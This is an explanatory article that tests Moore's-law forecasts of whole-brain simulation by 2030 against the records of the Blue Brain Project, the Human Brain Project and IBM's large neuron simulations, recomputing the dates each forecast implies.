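# Whole-brain simulation by 2030: the Moore's-law extrapolation and where it breaks

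## The arithmetic that gives 2030

A brain simulation is a computer model of how connected neurons behave over time. Neurons are the cells that carry the brain's electrical signals, and they influence one another through connections called synapses. When a neuron receives enough input within a short time, it fires a brief pulse that travels to other neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Since the mid-2000s, research groups have simulated ever larger networks of neurons on supercomputers, and by September 2026 some of these networks had as many neurons as a human brain.

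For years, people have estimated when computers could simulate a whole human brain. A well-known kind of forecast starts from a small piece of simulated brain tissue, assumes that the simulated size doubles at a fixed interval, and calculates dates for simulating a mouse, a cat and a human brain, the last around 2030. Published forecasts of this kind use different starting points and reach different years. The calculation takes only a few minutes by hand, and doing it shows that some inputs hardly matter while others change the answer by decades.

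### Simulation and emulation

A brain simulation need not match any real brain, so a million model neurons wired together at random and set running would qualify. A whole-brain emulation must be built from measurements of a brain and match it closely enough to reproduce its function and behaviour. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, describes it as one-to-one modelling of the function of the entire brain, in which a machine scans the brain and software decodes the circuitry, resulting in a program with the same functions as the original.

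The online study notes *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* list three technologies needed for whole-brain emulation: scanning in enough detail, translating the scans into a model, and hardware fast enough to run the model. The doubling argument covers only the hardware, so at best it gives the year in which a computer could run an emulation if one existed.

Model neurons also vary widely in detail. A point neuron has no spatial shape and consists of one or a few equations. In the most common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a single voltage rises with each input, leaks away between inputs, and triggers a pulse when it crosses a threshold. A biophysical neuron has many compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels (the pores that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane). Simulating a biophysical neuron takes far more computation, and readers can't tell from a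 neuron count alone which kind a simulation used.

### What Moore's law says

The doubling interval usually comes from Moore's law, which describes the number of components on a chip. In 1965, Gordon Moore wrote that this number would double every year. In 1975, he revised the interval to roughly two years (Mollick, 2006). According to the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50*, he made the change after adding newer products, including microprocessors and memories, to the handful of simple circuits he had started from.

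Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* traces the 18-month figure that most people remember to David House, another Intel executive, at around the same time, and adds that Moore never formally agreed to it. Moore's own charity, the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, gives the yearly and two-yearly versions in its biography of him and then reports that the industry "now states approximately every 18 months", so the term "Moore's law" can refer to any of three intervals.

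The extrapolation is also unclear about what is doubling. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) pointed out that Moore had counted transistors per unit of area, while forecasters wanted speed. Until then, the two had risen together so closely that the difference hadn't mattered much. Bostrom proposed using "Moore's law" to mean the doubling of computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. A forecast about brains depends on another quantity, the number of neurons a machine can simulate, which follows chip density only if memory, the links between processors and the budget keep up.

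### The formula and its dates

Written out, the forecast is one line:

year = start + T × log2(k × N_target / N_start)

N_start is the number of neurons in the first simulation, N_target is the number in the brain to be simulated, and T is the doubling time in years. The logarithm to base 2 converts the ratio into a number of doublings. The factor k is the increase in computing power needed per neuron, and it is 1 if the large simulation treats each neuron exactly as the small one did. It rises if the neurons are modelled in more detail or the simulation has to run faster. For example, if the first simulation needed 100 seconds of computing for each second of brain activity and the final one has to run in real time, k is 100.

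The calculation starts with a cortical column from a rat, a small cylinder of cortex with about 10,000 neurons, which the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland modelled in 2006. The start date is the end of that year, and k is 1. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* and the tissue-mechanics review *The Networking Brain* both give a mouse brain about 70 million neurons, 7,000 times as many as the column. Twelve doublings give a factor of 4,096 and thirteen give 8,192, so reaching a mouse brain takes 12.8 doublings. A cat brain, at about 1 billion neurons, takes 16.6, and a human brain, with 8.6 million times as many neurons as the column, takes 23.0.

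| Brain | Neurons | Doublings | T = 12 months | T = 18 months | T = 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 70 million | 12.8 | 2019 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Cat | 1 billion | 16.6 | 2023 | 2031 | 2040 |
| Human | 86 billion | 23.0 | 2030 | 2041 | 2053 |

The date 2030 appears in only one column of the table, and it requires a doubling every year for 23 years. Moore abandoned that pace for chips in 1975. At his revised pace of one doubling every two years, the date for the human brain moves to 2053. Yearly doubling had some basis, though. In 1997 Bostrom interpreted the latest data on processor speed as suggesting a doubling time as short as twelve months, and supercomputer performance can grow faster than chip performance for a while if owners buy more chips. Three of the table's dates (the mouse at 12 and 18 months, the cat at 12) had passed by October 2026, which makes the argument easier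 to test than most long-range forecasts.

Bostrom's own forecast has the same form but counts operations instead of neurons. He took 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, let every synapse carry 100 signals a second at 5 bits a signal, and arrived at about 10^17 operations per second for a human brain. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10^12. He concluded that the necessary machine would exist by about 2015 with yearly doubling, or 2024 with doubling every 18 months. (The product is really 2.5 × 10^17, which is 17.3 doublings away and gives just those years.)

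The blog post *Artificial Brain in 10 Years?* (2009) comes closer to the ladder in the table, since it runs from a 10,000-neuron column to a brain of 100 billion neurons. With doublings every 18 months, it gets 36 years, or about 2045. The formula gives 35 years; the post seems to have rounded up to 24 whole doublings. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, had just told a conference that an artificial human brain was ten years off, and the post used Moore's law to show that he was too optimistic, though the same arithmetic led another audience to expect a brain by 2030.

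The closest published match for the 2030 date is a list in Chace's *Startling progress in brain simulation*, which credits the idea to a Reddit comment. The list begins with a run on Japan's K computer that simulated 1% of a human brain's neurons and took 40 minutes to compute each second of activity. Going up in steps of about 18 months, it reaches 77% of a brain in January 2030 and 115% in June 2031. At that point each simulated second still takes about 14 seconds to compute, and the list doesn't reach real time until 2037. Up to 2031, nearly every step multiplies the number of neurons by 1.5 and also divides the running time by 1.5, so the total work grows 2.25-fold per step, whereas the 18-month form of Moore's law allows only a doubling. This mistake amounts to assuming a doubling time of about 15 months. Chace mentions that the forecast relies on a simplification of Moore's law and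 calls this a quibble, but in the table above the choice among the popular versions of the law changes the date by 23 years.

In Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010), the inventor Ray Kurzweil also predicted that around 2030 scientists would reverse-engineer the brain well enough to simulate it.

### Which inputs move the date

Of the numbers in the calculation, the neuron count affects the date least. If the count is off by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling period, which is one year in the fastest column of the table and two years in the slowest.

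Counts of the neurons in the human brain are less certain than their reputation suggests, but the uncertainty has little effect on the forecast date. The familiar figure of 86 billion comes from four male brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated that such a small sample only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same technique on five women's brains and gave a range of 61 to 73 billion. The two ranges barely touch, and Goriely found no good explanation for the gap. The figure of 100 billion in older forecasts had no clear source and became established in the literature around 1991. Going from 61 to 99 billion takes 0.7 of a doubling, which is about eight months at one doubling per year.

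The discrepancy is larger for cats. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, counted the cells in one hemisphere of a single cat and doubled the result, which gave 1.2 billion neurons for the whole brain and 250 million for the cerebral cortex. Discover's *IBM's billion neuron simulation can match a cat's brainpower* reported that the cat-scale simulation IBM announced in 2009 had 1 billion neurons and was comparable to the cortex alone. That is four times the later count for a cat's cortex, or two doublings.

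Much of the trouble here comes from whether a forecast counts the whole brain or only the cortex. *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations* (Dharmendra Modha, 2007) puts one hemisphere of a mouse's cortex at roughly 8 million neurons, so both hemispheres have about 16 million of the brain's 70 million. The human cortex has about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, and most of the rest are in the cerebellum. A forecaster who writes "brain" but counts only the cortex therefore shrinks the target by a little over two doublings for either species. The difference is modest but easy to miss when comparing two announcements.

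Each tenfold rise in k, the added computation per neuron, requires 3.3 more doublings. These take 3.3, 5 or 6.6 years at doubling times of 12, 18 or 24 months. Bostrom gives the same rule in a footnote, with each extra order of magnitude delaying the date by three to five years. A tenfold increase is small in this field. If each neuron in the human simulation needed a thousand times as much computation as a neuron in the simulated column, the three human dates would become 2040, 2056 and 2073.

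Replacing detailed neurons with point neurons makes k smaller than 1, which reduces the number of doublings needed. If each neuron takes a thousandth of the computation, the dates for a human brain are 2020, 2026 and 2033. With the target fixed at 86 billion neurons, a forecaster can therefore reach any preferred year from 2020 to 2073 by choosing reasonable-looking values of T and k.

Bostrom's paper shows how much the date depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Alongside 10^17 operations per second, he gave a lower figure of 10^14 from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared the retina with programs that find edges in a robot's camera image and scaled up the result to the whole brain. The lower figure brought the date forward to between 2004 and 2008. It depends on engineers being able to replace groups of 1,000 neurons with something that does the same job with less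 computation. Bostrom thought it likely that strongly simplified neurons would be enough, but he also wrote that nobody knew how much of the detail was inessential, and that too little was known about the neocortex to simulate it this efficiently.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula omits several conditions that the 2030 date depends on. Hardware capacity must keep growing at a steady rate, and someone must be able to pay for the machine and its electricity. A neuron must take no more computation to simulate inside a whole brain than in a small piece of one, unless k allows for the difference. Researchers must know the wiring and the properties of the cells, and a completed run must count as success.

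Bostrom was more careful about assuming steady growth than many who later made the same kind of calculation. He gave Moore's law about fifteen years of predictive power from 1997. He wrote that speeds might well keep doubling after 2012, but that nobody could use the law to argue that they would. The ladder's most optimistic date for a human brain is 18 years after that. Bostrom also assumed that memory would keep pace with speed, because computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and he concluded that speed would be the bottleneck. Forecasts based only on doublings of speed rely on the same assumption, usually without stating it.

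Funding also affects the date, because people who study brains seldom own the world's fastest computer. Bostrom allowed up to a further decade for them to get one as fast. Electricity may be the harder limit. *A future timeline*, a set of projections for artificial minds, also assumes a doubling every 18 months, or roughly a factor of ten every five years, but it warns that large simulations on conventional computers will probably hit a power barrier. It says the scaling might still be achievable at a prohibitive cost. It projects that the work will move to neuromorphic hardware, chips whose circuits imitate neurons.

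A forecaster who multiplies the computation needed for one column by the number of columns leaves out the possibility that each neuron may take more computation to simulate in a larger network. A column cut out of the cortex has lost most of its outside connections. A whole-brain simulation has to include them, so its processors must pass signals to one another across the entire machine. Chace gives a similar caveat, that complications may arise when the simulated 1% has to interact with the other 99%.

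A simulation meant to match a real brain needs measurements of real neurons at work, and scientists' capacity to record them is growing far more slowly than the simulations are. Stevenson and Kording estimated in 2011 that the number of neurons that can be recorded at once doubles every 7.4 years, and Stevenson has since revised that to 6, according to *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a post on the neuroscience blog xcorr. Over the 23 years in which the ladder multiplies simulated neurons by 8.6 million, a six-year doubling time multiplies recorded neurons by about 14. The post also discusses whether the pace itself is increasing, but it would have to increase enormously to close that gap. *A future timeline* cites the same 2011 estimate as evidence that methods for gathering data are improving exponentially, as chips are. That is true, but a doubling time of six or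 seven years makes the improvement slow. A Scientific American essay on the dispute over IBM's cat simulation was more cautious about brain-like computers. It said they would require enough computing power and sufficiently complete knowledge of the brain, and it set no date.

Any network of the right size would meet the formula's criterion for success, but size is a poor guide to what a brain does. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number, with 97.5% of them in the cerebellum. By the formula, simulating an elephant brain would take 1.6 more doublings than simulating a human one. A programmer who had just run 86 billion neurons could meet that target by tripling the network, without learning anything about elephants. The Allen Institute's *How far are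 we from a human brain simulation* uses the word "simplified" to describe what supercomputers can now run at the scale of a mammal's brain.

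## The Blue Brain Project: from a rat column to a human brain by 2023

The 10,000-neuron column at the start of the calculation came from the Blue Brain Project, which IBM and the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) launched in Switzerland in July 2005. The project planned to scale up from the column to a simulated human brain by 2023, seven years before the earliest date in the first section's table.

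Henry Markram, the project's leader, wanted to simulate neurons in detail from the beginning. Markram (2006) accepted that networks of point neurons are useful for exploring ideas, but objected that modellers can make such a network perform a task in many different ways and can't tell which of them the brain uses. He proposed to copy the cells and connections of real tissue as closely as possible, so each neuron took a lot of computation to simulate. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* reports that after IBM announced a cat-scale simulation in November 2009, Markram called it a "hoax".

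### The column and its computer

The column is a cylinder of tissue about 0.5 mm wide and 1.5 mm high from a two-week-old rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. Markram's laboratory had spent ten years recording from thousands of neurons in this kind of tissue. Mouse neurons were too small for detailed recordings from their branches, and a cat model would have required a very large number of new experiments. The most advanced comparable model Markram cited had 3,650 neurons with about 100 compartments each.

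To build the column, the team took the 3D shapes of recorded cells, repaired the damage from slicing the tissue, and produced varied copies of each type. Software then inserted ion channels into each model cell and adjusted them until the cell's electrical behaviour matched the recordings. Another program found contacts between the branches of neighbouring cells and placed synapses there. *Reverse-Engineering the Brain*, a 2008 set of slides by Markram and Schürmann, states that the team could repeat the whole process within a week.

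The model had 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses. Each neuron had about 350 compartments, each with about 20 ion channels, so the computer had to track 3.5 million voltages, compared with 10,000 for a network of the same number of simple point neurons. Even this was a compromise, since representing a neuron's branches accurately takes tens of thousands of compartments, as Markram had written. The simulation ran on a four-rack IBM Blue Gene/L supercomputer with 8,192 processors, 2 terabytes of memory and a peak speed of 22.4 trillion floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s). Markram described systems of the same design with up to 64 racks.

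Many accounts, like the table in the first section, date the column to 2006. According to the Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements*, the team generated a first column with a simplified neuron model in the summer of 2006, then announced an initial model of the rat column and the end of the project's first phase on 26 November 2007. Starting from the 2007 model would make every date in the table about eleven months later.

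### The plan for a human brain

In their 2008 slides, Markram and Schürmann multiplied the column by 20,000 to get a rat brain, and multiplied that by 1,000 to get a human brain. (This gives 200 billion neurons, but the slides list 100 billion, which requires one fewer doubling of computing power.) They estimated the computer they would need for each size. In the table, slowdown means the seconds of computing needed to simulate one second of brain activity.

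| Tissue | Neurons | Speed (FLOP/s) | Memory | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat column | 10,000 | 10^13 | 1 terabyte | 10 to 100 |
| Rat brain | 200 million | 10^15 | 100 terabytes | 5,000 to 50,000 |
| Human brain | 100 billion | 10^18 | 100 petabytes | about 43,000 |

In the plan, the number of neurons grows 20,000-fold between the rat column and the rat brain, while the computer becomes only about 100 times faster. Markram and Schürmann closed most of the gap by giving each processor about 500 neurons instead of one and letting the simulation run 500 times slower. An exascale machine, which does 10^18 operations per second, would take half a day to simulate one second of activity in a human brain. They estimated that 10^21 FLOP/s would reduce this to a few seconds, and that 10^23 would let researchers simulate a year of brain development in a day. All these estimates assume electrical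 models of neurons. The slides list blood vessels, genes, proteins and glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) as further details someone might want to include.

An exascale machine is about 45,000 times as fast as the four racks in Lausanne, a difference of 15.4 doublings. If the project's computer had doubled in speed every year from the end of 2007, it would have reached exascale in the first half of 2023. The target year therefore fits the hardware estimate only if speed doubles every year and each simulated second takes twelve hours to compute.

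The project's published milestones were measured in neurons. By 2011 the team had joined 100 columns into a network of 1 million neurons, and it expected to simulate a human brain of 100 billion neurons by 2023, according to Guinness World Records' *Most advanced synthetic human brain*. As an intermediate step, it planned to simulate a rat brain of 100 million neurons in 2014.

| Step | Growth | Time allowed | Implied doubling time |
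|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (2008) to 1 million (2011) | 100-fold | 3 years | 5.4 months |
| 1 million (2011) to 100 million (2014) | 100-fold | 3 years | 5.4 months |
| 100 million (2014) to 100 billion (2023) | 1,000-fold | 9 years | 10.8 months |

All three steps are faster than even the original, yearly version of Moore's law. A research group can keep up that pace for a few years by moving from a small computer to a large one, and with four racks the project had room to do that. But the plan required the size of the simulation to double about every eight months for fifteen years. Starting from the million neurons of 2011, yearly doubling would reach 100 billion in 2028, and doubling every two years would take until about 2044.

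The 2011 network is also weaker evidence of progress than its size suggests. Joining 100 columns multiplies the number of neurons by 100 but requires far less new knowledge about the brain than modelling 100 different pieces of tissue. Guinness lists the network as an emulation of a human brain, although its columns were models of rat tissue. The network isn't among the 2011 events on the project's own timeline.

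### Markram's ten years and Novella's 36

On 22 July 2009, Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that building the brain was possible and that "we can do it within 10 years". He said that if he succeeded, he would send a hologram to talk to the audience. Press reports quoted him as saying "a human brain", but in the transcript of the documentary *In Silico* from Film Platform (2024), the closing words of the talk are "the brain". He doesn't seem to have later disputed the usual reading that he meant a human brain. Orbiter (2019) marked the tenth anniversary of the talk by noting that he had not succeeded.

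Going from 10,000 neurons to 100 billion in ten years requires doubling the number every 5.2 months. The neurologist Steven Novella replied the day after the talk, in *Artificial Brain in 10 Years?*, and expected hardware to be the biggest limit. He started from Markram's remark that each neuron needed the processing power of a laptop. One supercomputer could handle 10,000 neurons, so a brain of 100 billion would need 10 million supercomputers. Increasing computing power by a factor of 10 million takes 23.25 doublings, or 34.9 years at 18 months each. Novella's rounded figure of 36 years should therefore have been 35, and the date 2044.

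The running speed Novella assumed affects the date much more than the rounding does. He scaled up the column at its existing speed, which according to the 2008 slides was 10 to 100 seconds of computing for each second of activity. Simulating a human brain in real time takes another 3.3 to 6.6 doublings, which moves the date to between 2049 and 2054. If researchers accept half a day of computing per second of activity on an exascale machine, they need only 15.4 doublings in total, and the date is 2032. None of these dates is close to 2019, so Novella was right about the ten-year claim at any of these speeds.

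### What the project built

In 2014, the year planned for a complete rat brain, the team finished reconstructing a small block of rat cortex, and it published the result in *Cell* in October 2015. According to Zusi's *Digital Rat Brain*, the model had 31,000 neurons of 207 subtypes and about 37 million synapses, but left out blood vessels and non-neuronal cells. It was three times the size of the 2007 column, but the rat brain planned for 2014 would have had about 3,200 times as many neurons as the model.

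Most of the eight years had gone into biological detail. The team had to work out where the synapses were without tracing them under a microscope. According to the Blue Brain Project's *FAQ*, the branches of neurons touch at roughly a billion points in a piece of brain the size of a pinhead. Applying rules about how synapses form leaves about 40 million places where a synapse can exist. The team then ran virtual experiments on the block and compared the results with earlier experiments on living animals. The Blue Brain Project reports a range of matches and concludes that the digital tissue behaves like real brain tissue. The matches were good evidence of this for a block of 31,000 cells under the tested conditions. Chris Eliasmith, whose group had simulated 2.5 million much simpler neurons in 2012, told Scientific American that the paper wouldn't persuade scientists who already opposed Markram's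 approach.

Markram said in the same article that the model made a billion calculations for every 25 microseconds of activity and that a human brain would need a billion times more. The first figure fits the project's statement that one neuron takes about 20,000 equations, since 31,000 neurons then require 620 million per time step. The second is harder to explain, because a human brain has only 2.8 million times as many neurons as the block. The remaining factor of about 360 would have to come from more computation per neuron, which is k in the formula. A billion-fold increase takes 30 doublings. Starting from 2015, that would take until 2045 if computing power doubled every 12 months, 2060 if every 18 months, and 2075 if every 24 months.

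In 2019 the project published rules for wiring the whole mouse neocortex and used them to generate versions of a network with 10 million neurons and 88 billion synapses. These versions were statistical estimates based on sparse data, far from a connectome, which is a traced map of a real brain's connections. In September 2023 the project released a model of part of the rat's somatosensory cortex with more than 4 million detailed neurons and 14 billion connections. The plan had called for a simulation of the human brain by that year, and the human brain has over 20,000 times as many neurons as this model.

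Blue Brain's models grew from 10,000 neurons in November 2007 to 4 million in September 2023, doubling every 22 months on average, which is close to the pace Moore settled on in 1975. At that rate, a model of this kind would reach 86 billion neurons in about 2050. But the growth was very uneven, with each doubling taking nearly five years between the 2007 column and the 2015 block and about 13 months after that. At the faster pace, a model would reach 86 billion neurons in 2040. With so few data points, neither date deserves much confidence.

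By then the project no longer planned to simulate a human brain. In its FAQ, it denies having that goal and says it aims to complete a first draft of a whole mouse brain by around 2024, with about 100 million neurons of some 1,000 types and most of their roughly one trillion synapses. In a 2020 interview, Markram gave a range of 2024 to 2028.

The Blue Brain Project ended in December 2024. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes detailed models for most parts of the mouse brain and simplified ones for the areas scientists know less about. It adds that the models represent average information about neurons and connections and don't copy any specific brain. By the definition in the first section, such a model is a simulation but not an emulation. For humans, the project's *Blue Brain’s Scientific Milestones* mentions only an initial draft of part of the brain.

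### The Human Brain Project

The change of goal had much to do with a second, larger project. In 2010 Blue Brain researchers helped form a European consortium, the Human Brain Project, and made reconstructing and simulating the whole human brain a key objective. The European Commission chose it in January 2013 as one of its first two flagship research projects, and it ran from October 2013 to September 2023. It received 607 million euros from the EU, according to *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024).

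Many neuroscientists objected from the beginning. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* reported an uproar in 2013 over the idea and the size of the budget. In 2014 more than 750 researchers signed an open letter to the Commission that criticised the project's narrow approach and threatened a boycott. The dispute was partly about the removal of cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from the core of the project. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, called a large-scale simulation of the brain radically premature. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton argued that the project's researchers had no idea how to get such a large system to learn. Both men questioned whether anyone knew enough to build the model, a problem that a faster computer would not have solved.

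The project's defenders replied that they too were uncertain about large simulations. They described a simulated human brain as a vision and a target, and expected the benefits to come from technology researchers would develop on the way. This is a reasonable defence of the spending, because databases and simulation software can be useful even if the target is never met. But it doesn't support the forecast, because the project could produce useful tools whether a simulated human brain was ten years away or a hundred.

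After a 2015 review, a 22-member board replaced the three-person executive committee that Markram led. A 2016 restructuring spread the money set aside for brain simulation more widely among neuroscience groups. Pipa and colleagues describe the project's specific objective as a shared digital infrastructure for collecting, analysing and modelling brain data, and they count the resulting platform, EBRAINS, as a success. Their highlights include software for modelling individual patients' brains, which doctors were testing in an epilepsy trial, and a detailed atlas of the human brain, but not a cell-by-cell simulation of one.

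### Why the human brain didn't arrive

In *The Markram Interviews Part Three*, Mackenzie asked Markram in 2020 whether he had failed. Markram answered that the project had passed most of its key milestones and was very close to a complete digital brain. He blamed the delay mainly on data. He had expected neuroscientists to adopt open science quickly, share their measurements in databases and agree on labelling standards, but this had happened only in part. He also called his public statements "vision statements" and said that the grants had set out more specific scientific goals.

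Computing held the project back. The project writes in its FAQ that it had followed the computer industry's targets and expected large enough machines sooner. EPFL's first Blue Gene had a peak of 22.4 TFLOP/s in 2005, and Blue Brain 5, which the project chose in 2018, started with about 800. That is one doubling every 30 months, slower than any version of Moore's law in the first section. The project later added 880 nodes to the original 327 and also won time on larger machines at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. In 2019 Idan Segev, a neuroscientist who worked with the project, said that its model of the mouse cortex had become too heavy for the supercomputers it was using.

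Better software partly made up for slow hardware. Finding the contact points between branches in a pinhead-sized piece of tissue took two weeks on the 2005 computer, and later only seconds. Segev's university and the project also developed a method for simplifying detailed neurons while preserving their responses to input, which lowers the k in the formula. But Markram told Mackenzie that for a human brain he would need a computer 1,000 times as powerful as the project's. Multiplying Blue Brain 5's initial speed by 1,000 gives 0.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, close to the exascale estimate of 2008.

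The project also lacked measurements that a bigger computer could not have supplied, and the mouse brain shows this best. The 2008 slides gave the requirements for simulating a rat brain of 200 million neurons as 10^15 FLOP/s and 100 terabytes of memory. Blue Brain 5 began with 0.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s and 96 terabytes of main memory, and a mouse brain has between a third and half as many neurons as that rat brain. By the project's estimate, the computer was about large enough for a mouse, yet the project finished with simplified models for the less-studied areas. The estimate may have been too low, because it assumed 10^11 synapses for a rat, and the project later put the smaller mouse brain at around 10^12.

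The project needed six years and more than a million recordings from over 18,000 cells to map the behaviour of just one family of ion channels, the largest. Researchers also could not draw enough neurons by hand under a microscope to fill a whole brain, so the project developed mathematics for generating artificial neurons from a few examples. The same approach could work for a human brain, but Markram acknowledged that far less data exists for humans than for mice.

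The change of aim explains why the 2023 date passed with so little notice. From 2013, Blue Brain's Swiss funding of around $22 million a year was for a first draft of a mouse brain, and the Human Brain Project had taken on the human one. After the 2016 restructuring redirected the Human Brain Project's funding, no project was working towards the 2023 forecast. The change probably caused little delay, since a team that still could not finish a mouse brain in full detail in 2024 would hardly have completed a human one in 2023.

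The Blue Brain Project writes in its FAQ that nobody has yet started trying to simulate the human brain. It estimates that an effort with massive funding and international collaboration could produce a rough first draft in about ten years.

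## IBM's mouse, rat and cat simulations and the forecast for 2019

Blue Brain used most of its computing power to model each neuron in detail. Other researchers left out that detail and could run much larger networks. One of these networks had more neurons than a human brain in 2005, before Blue Brain had a working model of a cortical column.

### One second in 50 days

On 27 October 2005, Eugene Izhikevich of The Neurosciences Institute in San Diego finished running a model with 100 billion neurons and almost 10^15 synapses. It represented a sheet of mammalian cortex 300 mm square, along with parts of the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex. In *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, Izhikevich reports that the model neurons had firing properties like those of real ones and that the network produced some of the brain's rhythms. The synapses had fixed strengths, so the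 network could not learn. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on a cluster of 27 processors.

By the formula in the first section, this run needed no more doublings of size, but it was too slow. It took fifty days, or 4.3 million seconds, to simulate one second, so reaching real time would take 22 doublings of speed, only one fewer than the 23 needed to scale from a 10,000-neuron column to a human brain. If speed doubled every year, the model would reach real time in late 2027. If it doubled every two years, that would happen in 2049.

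Izhikevich hoped to get there sooner by using far more processors. In a lecture at Texas Christian University, he said his group might reproduce real-time activity in a model of this size by 2016 with just under a million of them, according to TCU 360, the university's student news site. Going from 27 processors to a million would make the simulation about 37,000 times faster if the work divided perfectly. The processors themselves would have to be about 117 times faster to make up the rest, which means doubling their speed roughly every 18 months until 2016. More than two-thirds of the doublings in this forecast come from buying more processors, which anyone with enough money could do at once.

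### From mouse scale to cat scale

Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California wanted to learn how the brain computes so that engineers could build new kinds of computer. From late 2008 the US defence research agency DARPA funded the work through its SyNAPSE programme, which aimed to build electronic hardware on the scale of a brain. The group's simulator, C2, used point neurons, and its synapses learned by growing stronger or weaker depending on the timing of pulses in the two neurons they joined. Markram had been among the first to study this effect systematically.

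Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, lists the main runs up to that year. Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009) describe the two largest, both on Dawn, a Blue Gene/P supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. One run based its wiring on measurements of a cat's cortex, and the other drew connections at random from a probability distribution. The last column of the table shows each computer's memory divided by the number of synapses.

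| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Processors | Memory | Bytes per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of mouse scale, December 2006 | 8 million | 50 billion | 4,096 | 1 TB | 20 |
| Rat scale, April 2007 | 55 million | 442 billion | 32,768 | 8 TB | 18 |
| 1% of human scale, March 2009 | 200 million | 2 trillion | 32,768 | 32 TB | 16 |
| Cat scale, random wiring, 2009 | 0.9 billion | 9 trillion | 147,456 | 144 TB | 16 |
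| Cat scale, measured wiring, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | 147,456 | 144 TB | 16 |

The last column hardly changes, because memory set the size of each model. Modha (2007), in *FAQs and Summary*, explains that a simulation can run in near real time only if the state of every neuron and synapse fits in the computer's working memory. Each neuron has thousands of synapses, so the neurons themselves take up a negligible share of that memory. For the rat-scale model, the group had to fit each synapse into 16 bytes. Both cat-scale runs filled Dawn's memory, so the run with more neurons had fewer synapses per neuron, about 5,500 instead of 10,000.

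Between December 2006 and November 2009, the memory available to the group doubled about every five months, and its models grew at about the same rate. This is faster than any version of Moore's law, and the group managed it only by moving to ever larger machines. Growth was much slower over the longer period from 1956, when IBM researchers simulated 512 neurons. Reaching 1.6 billion took 53 years, or one doubling every 30 months.

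C2's running speed depended on how often its neurons fired. It updated every neuron at each time step, but it updated a synapse only when one of the two neurons it joined had fired. At an average of one pulse per neuron per second, or 1 hertz, the rat-scale model needed nearly 900 billion synapse updates and 55 billion neuron updates for each simulated second. Most of the work therefore rose in proportion to the firing rate, and IBM reported its slowdowns per hertz. Modha (2007), in *Supercomputing 2007*, gives 9 seconds of computing per simulated second per hertz for the rat-scale model. At an average rate of 5 hertz, a simulated second would take about 45 seconds.

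The best-known cat-scale figure, a slowdown of 83, is also per hertz. If the neurons fired eight times a second, the true slowdown would be about 660, within the range of 100 to 1,000 that Modha gave for the run. The figure of 83 comes from the model with random wiring. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues report 643 per hertz for the model with measured wiring, which had almost the same number of synapses. The more realistic model therefore ran nearly eight times slower, a difference of nearly three doublings.

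### A human cortex by 2019

Alongside its cat-scale results, IBM published a forecast for simulating a human cortex. Modha wrote that a human-scale simulation would probably need 4 petabytes of memory, and that running it in real time would take over 10^18 FLOP/s, the speed of an exascale machine. His group extended the trend in the speeds of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers since the early 1990s by ten years, and estimated that a machine would be fast enough in 2019.

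The forecast started from 4.5% of human scale. That figure matches the run with 0.9 billion neurons and 9 trillion synapses if a human has 20 billion neurons and 200 trillion synapses. *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (Fischetti, 2011) gives those human figures as totals for the brain, but 20 billion is roughly the number of neurons in the cortex. The whole human brain has 86 billion neurons, and the model had about 1% of that number.

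The required speed can be calculated from that run. Dawn ran at 0.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Multiplying by 22 for the size of the model and by 83 for the slowdown gives 0.92 × 10^18 FLOP/s, close to IBM's figure. The table below shows how quickly computing capacity would have to double in the ten years from November 2009.

| Goal | Growth needed | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cortex, as slow as the 2009 run | 22-fold | 4.5 | 27 months |
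| Human cortex in real time, firing at 1 hertz | 1,840-fold | 10.8 | 11 months |
| Human cortex in real time, firing at 8 hertz | 14,800-fold | 13.8 | 9 months |

The first goal required a doubling only every 27 months, which is slower than Moore's revised pace for chips and only slightly faster than the growth of IBM's own simulations since 1956. Real time required a doubling every 11 months, even assuming that neurons fire only once a second on average. Still, the forecast was in line with the trend in supercomputer speeds. Vu (2009) wrote in *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* that an exascale machine would be 1,000 times as fast as the best computers of 2009, and a thousandfold increase in ten years is one doubling a year. Computer Weekly's *Supercomputers will reach 'exascale' speeds within decade* reported that Hans Werner Meuer, a co-founder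 of the Top500 list of supercomputers, also expected exascale machines by 2019 and thought they would be powerful enough to simulate the human brain. The trend then slowed, and no computer passed 10^18 FLOP/s on the list's standard test until 2022.

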